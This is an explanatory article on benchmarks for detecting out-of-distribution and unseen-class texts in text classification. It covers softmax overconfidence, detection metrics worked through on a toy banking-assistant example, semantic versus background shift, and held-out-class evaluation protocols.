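# Benchmarks for detecting unseen classes in text classification

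## Why a text classifier needs to recognise inputs outside its classes

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one class on a fixed list. News archives use it to sort articles by topic. Dialogue systems, the programs behind voice assistants and customer-service chatbots, use it to identify a user's intent, meaning the action or information the user wants. The list is finite because somebody had to write it and collect example texts for every class. But people can type anything, and some of what they type belongs to no class on the list. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are shared datasets with agreed scoring rules, to test whether a classifier can detect such texts.

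Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) describe three exchanges between a user and a personal finance assistant in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, which introduced the CLINC150 query collection. In the first, the user asks for an account balance, which the assistant supports, and the classifier identifies the intent correctly. In the second, the user asks for something the assistant does not support, but the classifier assigns the request to one of its intents anyway, and the user gets an unrelated answer. In the third, the classifier recognises that a request is unsupported, and the assistant gives a fallback reply. Larson and colleagues call unsupported requests out-of-scope queries and regard them as inevitable, since few users know exactly what a system can do.

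### How a known class always wins

Most classifiers compute their output in a way that produces an unrelated answer when an input fits none of their classes. Many of them build on BERT, a neural network first trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and places a special marker in front. The network then passes the sequence through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version, in which every token's representation draws on all the others. At the marker's position, the last layer produces a vector h, a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole text, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes.

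A final step turns this vector into a class. The classifier multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per class, and adds a list of offsets b. The result, z = Wh + b, holds one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_m))

Here m is the number of classes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives the same formula for classifiers in this family.

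Suppose the banking assistant has three intents, balance, transfer and lost card, and a user types "Do you offer student loans?" If the logits are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, their exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, which add up to about 8.0, so the probabilities are 62%, 23% and 15%. The assistant picks balance and tells the user how much money is in the account. If all three logits were five lower, at −3.4, −4.4 and −4.8, as might happen with a text that matches none of the classes, the probabilities would be the same, because the common factor cancels. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so it discards anything their overall level might have indicated about a poor fit. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so with m classes the top one always gets at least 1/m.

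This design relies on the closed-world assumption that every class encountered in use also appeared in training. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) points out that softmax divides the entire space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes, including the vast regions with no training examples. Training does not correct this, because it raises the probability of each text's given label, and that label is always one of the fixed classes, never "none of these".

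A classifier can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out that the exponential function used to compute the probabilities grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change them a great deal. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

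### Adding the option to reject

The remedy is to add an output for texts that belong to none of the known classes. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) define the task formally in *DOC*. The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is one of m known classes. The task is to use these pairs to build a function f that assigns a new text to one of the m classes or returns "reject". The function therefore has m + 1 possible outputs, but there are training examples for only m of them. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) set up the problem in the same way in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* and add that the extra class is a group that may contain many unrelated classes. Texts drawn from the same source and classes as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

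Training an extra class on a collection of unsupported texts can work when developers know what to expect. But Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argues in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that, in general, a detector trained on one collection of OOD data will probably do well on that collection and fail on OOD data of a different kind, because the possible kinds are practically endless. Lang and colleagues raise the same objection for language, and most of the research they survey therefore uses only ID texts.

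Most such methods compute a detection score s(x) for each text and reject the text if s(x) is at least a threshold λ. Otherwise, the system returns the classifier's top class. The score need not be a probability, and some papers reverse it so that low values mean OOD. The simplest choice uses the softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the probability of the top class, now known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones, even though it is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Because a detector needs only the ordering of the scores, one minus the MSP can serve as s(x).

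### Measuring a detector on ten texts

The ten requests below, with invented scores, are enough to work through the usual measures. Six belong to one of the assistant's three intents, and four belong to none of them.

| Request | True class | Top class | MSP | Score (1 − MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's my savings balance? | balance | balance | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Send £50 to Ana | transfer | transfer | 0.96 | 0.04 |
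| I've lost my debit card | lost card | lost card | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| How much does an overdraft cost? | none | balance | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Have I got enough for a £900 bill? | balance | balance | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Someone took my wallet | lost card | lost card | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Put the rent in Tom's account | transfer | transfer | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Do you offer student loans? | none | balance | 0.62 | 0.38 |
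| Can I bring my dog to the branch? | none | lost card | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| What's the weather in Leeds? | none | transfer | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the system rejects the last five requests. OOD is the positive class, so the three OOD requests among them, about loans, the dog and the weather, are true positives. The wallet and rent requests are false positives because the system supports them but rejected them. The overdraft question is a false negative because it is OOD, but the system accepts it and answers with an account balance. The remaining four requests are true negatives.

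Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of OOD texts that the system rejects, here 3 of 4 or 75%. Precision is the share of rejected texts that really are OOD, 3 of 5 or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of ID texts that the system rejects, 2 of 6 or 33%. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures because a detector that never rejected anything would score 98% if only 2 requests in 100 were OOD.

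All three rates depend on the threshold. To judge the score without choosing one threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores higher than a randomly chosen ID text, so it can easily be computed by hand by counting pairs. The four OOD and six ID texts form 24 pairs. The loans, dog and weather requests each outscore all six ID texts, and the overdraft question outscores three, so the OOD text scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs. This gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

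A related measure, the AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision reached at each OOD text, which here gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/7) / 4, or 89%. Random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set, here 40%, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

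FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of OOD texts. With only four OOD texts, the system has to catch all of them, so the threshold must drop to 0.12 to include the overdraft question. The system then also rejects the texts about the £900 bill, the wallet and the rent, which makes FPR95 3 of 6, or 50%. The overdraft question alone accounts for this result, since a threshold of 0.36 would catch the other three OOD texts with no false positives.

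Unlike these figures, macro-F1 takes into account whether an accepted text is assigned to the right class. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the known classes and "reject". At the threshold of 0.25, the system outputs balance three times, twice correctly and once for the overdraft request, so balance scores 4/5. Transfer and lost card each have one request classified correctly and one wrongly rejected, so each scores 2/3. Reject also scores 2/3 (6/9), and the average is 0.70. Many papers also report accuracy on the known classes. Here, the system classifies all six supported requests correctly without a threshold and four with it.

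Readers who compare FPR95 across papers have to check which class counts as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use OOD, as above. Lang and colleagues describe ID as the usual positive class, which makes FPR95 the share of OOD texts accepted when the system accepts 95% of ID texts. In the example, the system must then accept all six ID texts, which requires a threshold just above 0.35. It also accepts one of the four OOD texts, the overdraft question, so FPR95 is 25%, compared with 50% before from the same ten scores. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. Papers still differ, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts anomalies as positive and *Enhancing Deep Neural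 Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID inputs. The choice does not affect AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several research fields study unfamiliar inputs, and their names overlap. In open-set classification, also called open-world classification, a system must assign texts from known classes to the right class and reject the rest. OOD detection in the narrow sense requires only the decision to accept or reject. Anomaly detection typically works without class labels, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, and treats all normal data as one group. Discovery of new classes sorts the rejected inputs into groups. For example, *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) uses hierarchical clustering to do this for images.

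Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat OOD detection and open-set recognition as generally interchangeable for classification tasks, and require both to maintain accuracy on the known classes. The metric a paper reports is often a better guide to the task it tests than its title. Macro-F1 measures both assigning inputs to known classes and rejecting those outside them, while AUROC measures only rejection.

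Rejecting out-of-distribution (OOD) texts also differs from predicting classification errors. A classifier may confuse a transfer request with a balance request even though both are among its classes. A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) can indicate either an OOD text or an error of this kind, so Hendrycks and Gimpel test the two problems separately.

### What is at stake in deployment

Larson and colleagues care more about recall than precision on out-of-scope queries, because a missed query gets the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm produces a fallback message and an invitation to try again. The harm from a miss depends on what the system does with the label. Misfiling a news story is a nuisance, but an assistant that moves money after misreading a request does real damage.

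The safety argument for detection is that a classifier can otherwise fail silently. Hendrycks and Gimpel link this to AI safety with the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a person. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise place the concern chiefly in safety-critical applications. A detector only flags the difficult case so that it can be handled by other means, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as either human intervention or a more conservative fallback policy.

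Rejected texts also show developers what people want that the system lacks. The University of Illinois at Chicago's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* describes a cycle of three steps: reject texts of unseen classes, identify the classes among them with or without a user's help, then learn those classes without retraining from scratch. The later steps depend on the first, because developers who review the rejected texts won't see a student loan request that the classifier has labelled "balance".

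## Semantic shift and background shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) text may differ from in-distribution (ID) texts in its class or in the way it is written. A question to the banking assistant about student loans belongs to an unseen class because it is outside the assistant's list of intents. A request for a balance written in the language of a solicitor's letter belongs to a known class, even though its wording is unlike any of the training examples. Many test sets contain both kinds of difference, so a detector can score well by picking up unfamiliar wording without recognising unfamiliar requests.

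Arora, Huang and He (2021) named and defined two kinds of distribution shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. A semantic shift is a change in the features that determine a text's label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift is a change in the other features, such as style or source. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews might receive GoodReads book reviews, in which words like "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise but "book" replaces "movie".

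### The definition in symbols

Arora and colleagues represent a text x as a list of numbers φ(x) with two parts, the semantic features φ_s(x) and the background features φ_b(x). They assume that:

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) · p(φ_b(x))

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)) for every class y

p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x))

In words, the two parts do not overlap and are statistically independent, and background features are equally common in every class, but semantic features are not. Here p is the true distribution of texts and labels, which may differ from what a model learns. A semantic shift is a difference between training and test data in the distribution of φ_s(x), and a background shift is a difference in the distribution of φ_b(x). Since both often change at once, the paper classifies a pair of datasets by the more prominent change.

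The decomposition into semantic and background components comes from research on bacterial DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a model to estimate the probability of a genetic sequence, hoping that sequences from unknown bacteria would get low probabilities. This method detected them with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The estimate depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, so a sequence from unknown bacteria could get a high probability merely because it had a high proportion of them. Ren and colleagues treated such general statistics as background and the patterns specific to the known bacteria as semantic. They suggested that very common words are the background in text.

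### Why a classifier can miss a background shift

If the assumptions hold, a classifier's probabilities do not depend on background features at all. Arora and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

= p(φ_b(x) | y) · p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y)

∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y)

The symbol ∝ means the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every class. The second line splits the text into its two parts. The third drops the background term, which by assumption has the same value for every class.

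Suppose the solicitor's phrasing makes the background features of a balance request 1,000 times rarer than usual. The terms for balance, transfer and lost card all shrink by a factor of 1,000, which cancels when the classifier rescales them to sum to one, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) stays the same. But p(x) is the product of the semantic and background parts, so it falls by a factor of 1,000. A detector that rejects improbable texts would react to this request, but it would also react to one with rare semantic features, and we can't tell from p(x) alone which part made it small.

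### A simulation with two clusters

Arora and colleagues first tested this reasoning on artificial data, for which they could calculate both p(y | x) and p(x) exactly. Each data point has 200 coordinates, 40 semantic and 160 background, and belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The semantic coordinates average +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while the background coordinates average 0 in both. Every coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The best possible classifier uses only the 40 semantic coordinates, adding them up and doubling the total to get the log-odds of the first class.

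In the semantic shift experiment, OOD points have a different set of semantic coordinates from ID points, and the share r that the two sets have in common varies in steps of 10%. The paper describes a larger r as a stronger shift, but by its formula the shift weakens as r grows. The log-odds of ID points centre on +80 or −80, with a standard deviation of about 12.6. With no overlap, the coordinates that the classifier uses average 0 in the OOD points, so their log-odds centre on 0. Some OOD points still get very confident predictions, since log-odds of 10 correspond to a probability of 99.995%. This has little effect on AUROC, which depends only on how the points are ranked, because almost every ID point gets a more confident prediction. Both detectors come close to 100% with no overlap and fall to chance when the overlap is complete. With partial overlap, MSP generally does better, because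 p(x) also includes the random variation in the background coordinates.

The background shift moves every background coordinate by the same amount α. The number of background coordinates, out of 200 in total, also varies. The log-odds do not change, so a larger shift does not help MSP detect the shifted points, whereas p(x) falls as points move away from the clusters. With 160 background coordinates and an α of 0.5, for example, the average squared distance of a point from the centre of its original cluster rises from 200 to 240. The standard deviation of the squared distance among ID points is 20, so many of the shifted points are unusually far from the centre.

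### The same comparison on real text

No one can calculate the true probabilities for real text, so Arora and colleagues estimated them with two neural networks of similar size. To obtain MSP, they fine-tuned (trained further) RoBERTa, a 110-million-parameter successor to BERT, to classify the ID texts. To estimate p(x), they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, on the same texts and used its perplexity, which is high when the model predicts a text's words poorly.

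They compared these detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. In the two semantic pairs, the ID and OOD texts come from one collection and only the classes differ. One pair uses HuffPost news articles, with the five most frequent classes as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The other uses Wikipedia texts from DBPedia, with four of the 14 classes as ID. In the 12 background pairs, the task is the same but the ID and OOD texts come from different sources. Six of these pairs use film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. The other six use SNLI, MNLI and RTE, which are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the AUROC for six of the 14 pairs. Its last column is for a classifier they call an oracle because they trained it on examples of the OOD texts.

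| ID texts | OOD texts | Shift | MSP | Perplexity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 classes | News, other 36 classes | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other 10 classes | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 66.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 67.1 | 77.9 | 100.0 |
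| MNLI | RTE | Background | 76.5 | 68.0 | 96.7 |

MSP has the higher AUROC on both semantic pairs, and perplexity has the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The exception is MNLI with RTE, which is not a pure background shift because MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and RTE has two. Splitting MNLI by genre gives 20 more background pairs. Perplexity has the higher AUROC on all of them, and MSP's AUROC stays between 45% and 59%. The evidence on semantic shift is weaker because it comes from only two pairs, and on one of them, DBPedia, perplexity has the lower (better) FPR95 even though its AUROC is 13 points lower.

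On the news pair, the oracle scores below a RoBERTa detector that had no OOD examples, even though the oracle was trained on them. Arora and colleagues intended the oracle as an estimate of the best achievable result. It is a logistic regression trained on 80% of the test data and evaluated on the remaining 20%. But it represents each text only by the words it contains, regardless of their order, and has no pretraining from which to learn that "quarterback" and "touchdown" are related. RoBERTa is pretrained, so the oracle is not an upper bound. Its scores are more useful as a measure of how well vocabulary alone separates two sets of texts. On the 12 background pairs it scores at least 96.7%, so even a crude detector could tell these sources apart if it had examples of both.

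Two further experiments changed the size of the shift while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. The first added between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, from Wikipedia for the ID copies and from online comments for the OOD copies. Perplexity separated the ID and OOD copies better as the additions grew longer. The second started with 40 news classes as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as more classes moved.

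Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, repeated the comparison on eight pairs, including intent datasets, and found the same pattern. MSP averaged 77.8% on semantic shifts and perplexity 61.0%, while on background shifts MSP averaged 65.5% and perplexity 74.3%. Individual pairs can show the opposite. On ROSTD, a collection of requests to a dialogue system with unknown intents as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 85.1% and MSP 75.4%. In one of the two pairings of tweets with Wikipedia comments, a background shift, perplexity scored 34.6% and MSP 48.8%. The averages are a reasonable guide to which detector to try first, but the ranking may differ on a new dataset.

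To find the mechanism, Chen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa repeatedly while fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of SST-2 reviews. They measured how well a simple classifier could recover a sentence's length, or detect that two neighbouring words had swapped places, from the network's internal vectors. Sentiment accuracy rose during training, but accuracy on both tests fell, as did the ability to detect IMDB reviews from the same vectors. Fine-tuning thus pushes a real classifier towards the behaviour in the derivation by removing information that does not help with the label. The removal isn't complete, since MSP reaches 85.9% when Yelp is ID and SST-2 is OOD. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa detected Yelp reviews much better than the base version when IMDB was ID, and they suspect that it retained more background features.

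Some of these datasets differ partly in text length. According to Chen and colleagues, an IMDB review has 230 tokens on average and an SST-2 review 19. A text's probability shrinks with every word, so a detector that uses it without averaging over words will score long texts as unusual and short ones as normal. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, Arora and colleagues got an AUROC near zero this way, so they switched to perplexity. The problem persists in larger models. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) got an AUROC of 0.8% when they used the raw likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to separate newsgroup posts from SST-2 reviews.

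### Should a detector reject a background shift?

MSP scores low on background shifts partly because the classifier still works on the shifted texts. When trained on SST-2, RoBERTa correctly classifies 93.8% of SST-2 reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews. Its confidence on Yelp is therefore well founded, and a detector that rejected those reviews would discard correct answers. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, tested the same pair with two networks. MSP scored 54.3% with RoBERTa and 43.0% with ELECTRA, so ELECTRA tended to be more confident on the Yelp reviews than on the SST-2 reviews. The paper suggests that Yelp's longer texts contain more clues to their sentiment. MSP scored higher on a semantic shift between newsgroups, with 69.5% for RoBERTa and 63.2% for ELECTRA.

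Lang and colleagues note that when a shift leaves the label set unchanged, researchers usually try to make the classifier more robust. Yang and colleagues likewise expect a classifier to generalise to such inputs. But generalisation can fail, as when a classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on SNLI drops from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on RTE. Chen and colleagues therefore defend rejecting background-shifted texts where mistakes have serious consequences. For an assistant that has to recognise unsupported intents, though, the solicitor's balance request is an ID request in unusual language, and rejecting it is a false positive. A benchmark that labels such requests OOD would count that false positive as correct.

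### Cases that fit the definition badly

Some texts belong to a familiar class but contain unfamiliar evidence for it. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) introduced film reviews that crowd workers had revised to reverse their sentiment while changing as little as possible. In one revision, a remark that not all of the story makes full sense became "some of the story makes sense". Arora and colleagues count the revised reviews as a semantic shift from IMDB because the edits change the distribution of the words that indicate sentiment. The AUROC for detecting the revised reviews is 63.7% with MSP, 53.5% with perplexity and 77.5% with the oracle.

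Yet every edited review is still positive or negative, so there is no unseen class. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on images, instead defines semantic shift by labels, requiring that the OOD inputs share no classes with the training data. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) adopts the categories of Arora and colleagues but also describes semantically shifted text as having a meaning outside the label set. Under either of these definitions, the edited reviews are ID, and a model should classify them. A text can therefore count as semantically shifted under a definition based on features but not under one based on labels.

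The test sets that researchers build to expose weaknesses in inference models cause more trouble. Arora and colleagues used MNLI as ID and seven such sets as OOD:

| OOD set | How it differs from MNLI | Assigned shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Fixed sentence templates with many shared words | Background | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" | Background | 60.5 | 44.5 |
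| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" | Background | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times | Background | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| Spelling errors | Misspells one word | Background | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Antonym | Swaps in a word of opposite meaning | Semantic | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | Requires reasoning about numbers | Semantic | 75.8 | 27.5 |

Perplexity does best on only one of the five background sets, HANS, although it should do best on all of them. On the antonym set its AUROC is 4.5%, so it scores the OOD text as more normal than the ID text in over 95% of ID/OOD pairs. This happens because the second sentence in each antonym example repeats nearly all of the first, and repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. Reversing the score would detect the antonym examples very well, but nobody could know to reverse it without having seen them,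 and the reversed score would fail on HANS.

MSP has a different weakness, because a classifier can stay confident when a clue it learned in training becomes misleading. Many inference models, for example, learn that two sentences with many words in common probably agree. This rule works on much of the training data but fails on sets designed to break it. Arora and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that such examples "constitute a different type of OOD data". Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, give this type of clue its own category, biased features, which predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to it in the true distribution. This fills a gap in the original scheme, which defines features by the true distribution even though a classifier learns from a sample. Shifts are still hard to sort, however.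 The survey treats spelling changes as a semantic shift when they produce unseen words, whereas Arora and colleagues treat spelling errors as a background shift.

Many OOD texts differ from the training data in both ways. Someone who asks a bank about student loans will probably mention universities and tuition fees, so the new intent also involves new vocabulary. Researchers often create a more extreme mixture by taking the OOD texts from an unrelated dataset. Zhang and colleagues use "near OOD" for a semantic shift alone and "far OOD" when the domain changes too, while Jelenić and colleagues call either shift alone "near". Arora and colleagues leave out pairs from different tasks because users normally know what a system is for.

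When in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) texts differ in both classes and background, a detector's success is weak evidence that it recognises new classes. Chen and colleagues used newsgroup posts as ID texts and five unrelated datasets as OOD texts. A detector using RoBERTa without fine-tuning accepted only 0.01% of the OOD texts as ID at the threshold that accepted 95% of the posts. The same detector accepted an average of 71% of OOD texts when the ID and OOD texts differed mainly in their classes. Chen and colleagues infer that the newsgroup posts differ from the OOD texts mainly in background.

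A text can also become OOD without changing. If the bank hands lost cards over to another company and removes that intent from the assistant, "Someone took my wallet" becomes an unsupported request. A language model trained on the bank's old messages would still treat it as normal, and so would a classifier that had not been retrained. The experiment that moved news classes from ID to OOD ten at a time also changed the list of known classes, but it removed the articles from the training data as well. Yang and colleagues cover such cases by defining "distribution", for most tasks, as the distribution of labels, so that inputs are OOD if their labels do not overlap with the known ones. Whether a text is OOD then depends on the list of classes, and so does the boundary between semantic and background features. The word "card" is semantic if the assistant sorts requests by intent, but may be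 background if it sorts them by urgency.

### Can the two sets of features be separated?

The most serious objection to the decomposition is that semantic and background features aren't independent in real text. Style often varies with the class. Match reports and company results, for example, differ in tone and sentence structure as well as topic, so a news classifier can use style to tell them apart, and style then doesn't qualify as a background feature. A change of genre can also alter the semantic features. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of tweets, which tend to express sentiment through emotion more than film reviews do.

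Background and semantic features can also interact. For example, slang may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, which makes it a background feature by the definition. But "sick" is praise in slang and a complaint in formal prose, so the correct label depends on both the word and the style. The four assumptions allow this because they only make background and semantic features independent across all texts. The second line of the derivation needs them to be independent within each class, and when they aren't, even a perfect classifier's probabilities depend on the background.

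A further, practical difficulty is that Arora and colleagues never compute φ_s(x) or φ_b(x) for a real text. They look at two datasets and judge which kind of difference is more prominent, without measuring it. Ren and colleagues had already written that they assumed independence "for simplicity" and that splitting an input is not always easy. Arora and colleagues say the same of their assumption that the parts do not overlap. They argue that the framework still explains much of the difference between the two detectors, and that its failures show the need for a more explicit definition. The results support this claim. The split predicts fairly well which detector will do better when one kind of shift is large and the other small, but it doesn't provide a procedure for deciding whether a particular text is OOD.

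### A different dividing line in kFolden

*kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a detection method and seven test sets, divides shifts into semantic and non-semantic. The terms come from Hsu and colleagues, who call a shift non-semantic when a known class appears in another form, such as a sketch of an object shown in the training photographs. In *kFolden*, a non-semantic shift instead presents a different subcategory of a known class. For example, if the training texts are about real cars and the test texts are about toy cars, the shift is non-semantic because both belong to "car". The shift is semantic if the training classes are "car" and "bicycle" and the test classes are "train" and "plane".

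This conflicts with the paper's own definition of the task, which counts a text as OOD when its label is not among the training labels. In the non-semantic test sets, every OOD text has a label that is among them. The scores do not follow the pattern of Arora and colleagues either. In the paper's main comparison of the seven sets, RoBERTa with MSP gets its highest AUROC, 85.0%, on a non-semantic set that pairs Yahoo! Answers questions with news articles on the same five topics. It gets 52.8% on another non-semantic set, which pairs news articles with other news articles under the same four labels.

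The two definitions classify parts of the same collection differently. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains posts from 20 online discussion groups with names such as "comp.sys.ibm.pc.hardware". *kFolden* merges the groups into six broad topics, trains on posts from 11 groups and uses the other nine as OOD. It calls the shift non-semantic because the broad topics stay the same. Jelenić and colleagues keep the 20 groups as separate classes, train on the even-numbered ones and call the odd-numbered ones a semantic shift. A post about PC hardware from a group missing from the training data therefore belongs to an unseen class if the labels are individual groups, but to a known class if the label is just "comp".

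## Holding out classes to imitate unseen ones

A text is unseen if its class is not on the classifier's list, so researchers can create unseen classes by shortening the list. They take a fully labeled dataset, train a classifier on some of its classes and test it on all of them. The removed classes, called held-out classes, stand in for the topics and requests that nobody planned for.

### The procedure

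1. Choose a share of the classes at random as the known classes. This share is the known-class ratio.
2. Delete the texts of all other classes from the training data and from the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
3. Train the classifier on what is left.
4. Put the held-out classes back in the test set under the single label "unknown".
5. Score the system on the whole test set, counting a held-out text as correct only if the system rejects it.
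6. Repeat with new random choices and average the scores.

Shu and colleagues tested DOC, their open-world classifier, in this way on the 20 Newsgroups posts. Each group has about 1,000 posts, which they split into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. For the 25% setting, they randomly chose five of the 20 groups as known classes. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 posts from these groups and left the other 9,000 training posts unused. The test set covered all 20 groups, so about 1,500 posts belonged to known classes and 4,500 counted as unknown. DOC's macro-F1 over six classes (the five groups and rejection), averaged over ten draws, was 82.3%.

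Suppose one draw selects baseball, motorcycles, space, medicine and Christianity as the known classes. The system should then reject a post about ice hockey, even though it may share many words with the baseball posts. In another draw, hockey may be known and baseball held out. Averaging over draws only partly evens out such differences. There are 15,504 ways to choose five groups out of 20, and in ten draws, on average, about one group is never a known class.

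Raising the share of known classes from 25% to 75% gives the classifier 15 known groups instead of five and 9,000 training posts instead of 3,000, and it reduces the unseen share of test posts to a quarter. If a system scores differently at the two settings, the cause may be the larger number of classes to tell apart, the extra training data or the smaller share of unseen posts.

### Two versions from 2016

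Fei and Liu (2016) brought this protocol to text in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*. They credited Jain and colleagues' work on image recognition and Dalvi and colleagues' work on semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled data. Dalvi and colleagues had supplied labelled examples for only some of the classes, and their method could add new classes for documents that fitted none of those classes.

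Fei and Liu used the newsgroup posts and a set of Amazon reviews to be classified by product type, of which there were 50. They varied the number of classes in the test (10 or 20 newsgroups, and 10 to 50 product types) and trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those classes. In each of the 28 resulting settings, they averaged the results over ten random partitions. They do not explain why they chose these percentages. Later papers kept 25%, 50% and 75% but usually tested on every class in the dataset.

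When 100% of the classes are used in training, no test text belongs to an unseen class. Fei and Liu turned rejection off in this setting by lowering their threshold to zero, because several of the methods they compared did the same. The score therefore measures ordinary classification, and readers cannot use it to estimate how many texts the system would wrongly reject if nothing unseen arrived. In the other settings, some of the competing methods needed to know the proportion of unseen classes to set their thresholds. Fei and Liu list this requirement as a weakness, since an experimenter who chose the split knows the proportion but the developer of a working system does not.

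Hendrycks and Gimpel also held out classes in 2016 to test whether MSP could detect texts that resembled the training data but had a different subject. They trained small classifiers on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and on two collections of Reuters news stories, one with eight subjects and one with 52.

| Dataset | Known classes | Held-out classes | AUROC | AUPR | AUPR of random guessing | Average MSP on held-out texts |
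|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 15 | 5 | 75 | 45 | 16 | 65 |
| Reuters, 8 subjects | 6 | 2 | 92 | 56 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Reuters, 52 subjects | 40 | 12 | 95 | 60 | 7.2 | 47 |

All values after the class counts are percentages, and the AUPR columns treat held-out texts as positive. MSP did far better than guessing on all three datasets, but it detected held-out newsgroups much less well than held-out Reuters subjects. Accuracy on the known classes does not explain the gap, since the newsgroup classifier mislabelled 7.3% of known-class texts and the 40-subject Reuters classifier mislabelled 7.6%. Detection can be good even when held-out texts get a high average probability. On the smaller Reuters collection that average was 72%, higher than on the newsgroups, but the AUROC was 92% because texts on known subjects tended to get even higher probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel give one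 result per dataset and do not average over random choices of held-out classes. The gap could therefore come from the collections, the classifiers, which differed in design, or the particular classes held out.

### From topics to intents

Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, applied the 25%, 50% and 75% settings to dialogue systems, citing Fei and Liu, and Shu and colleagues, as the examples they followed. They used SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant with seven intents, and ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with 18.

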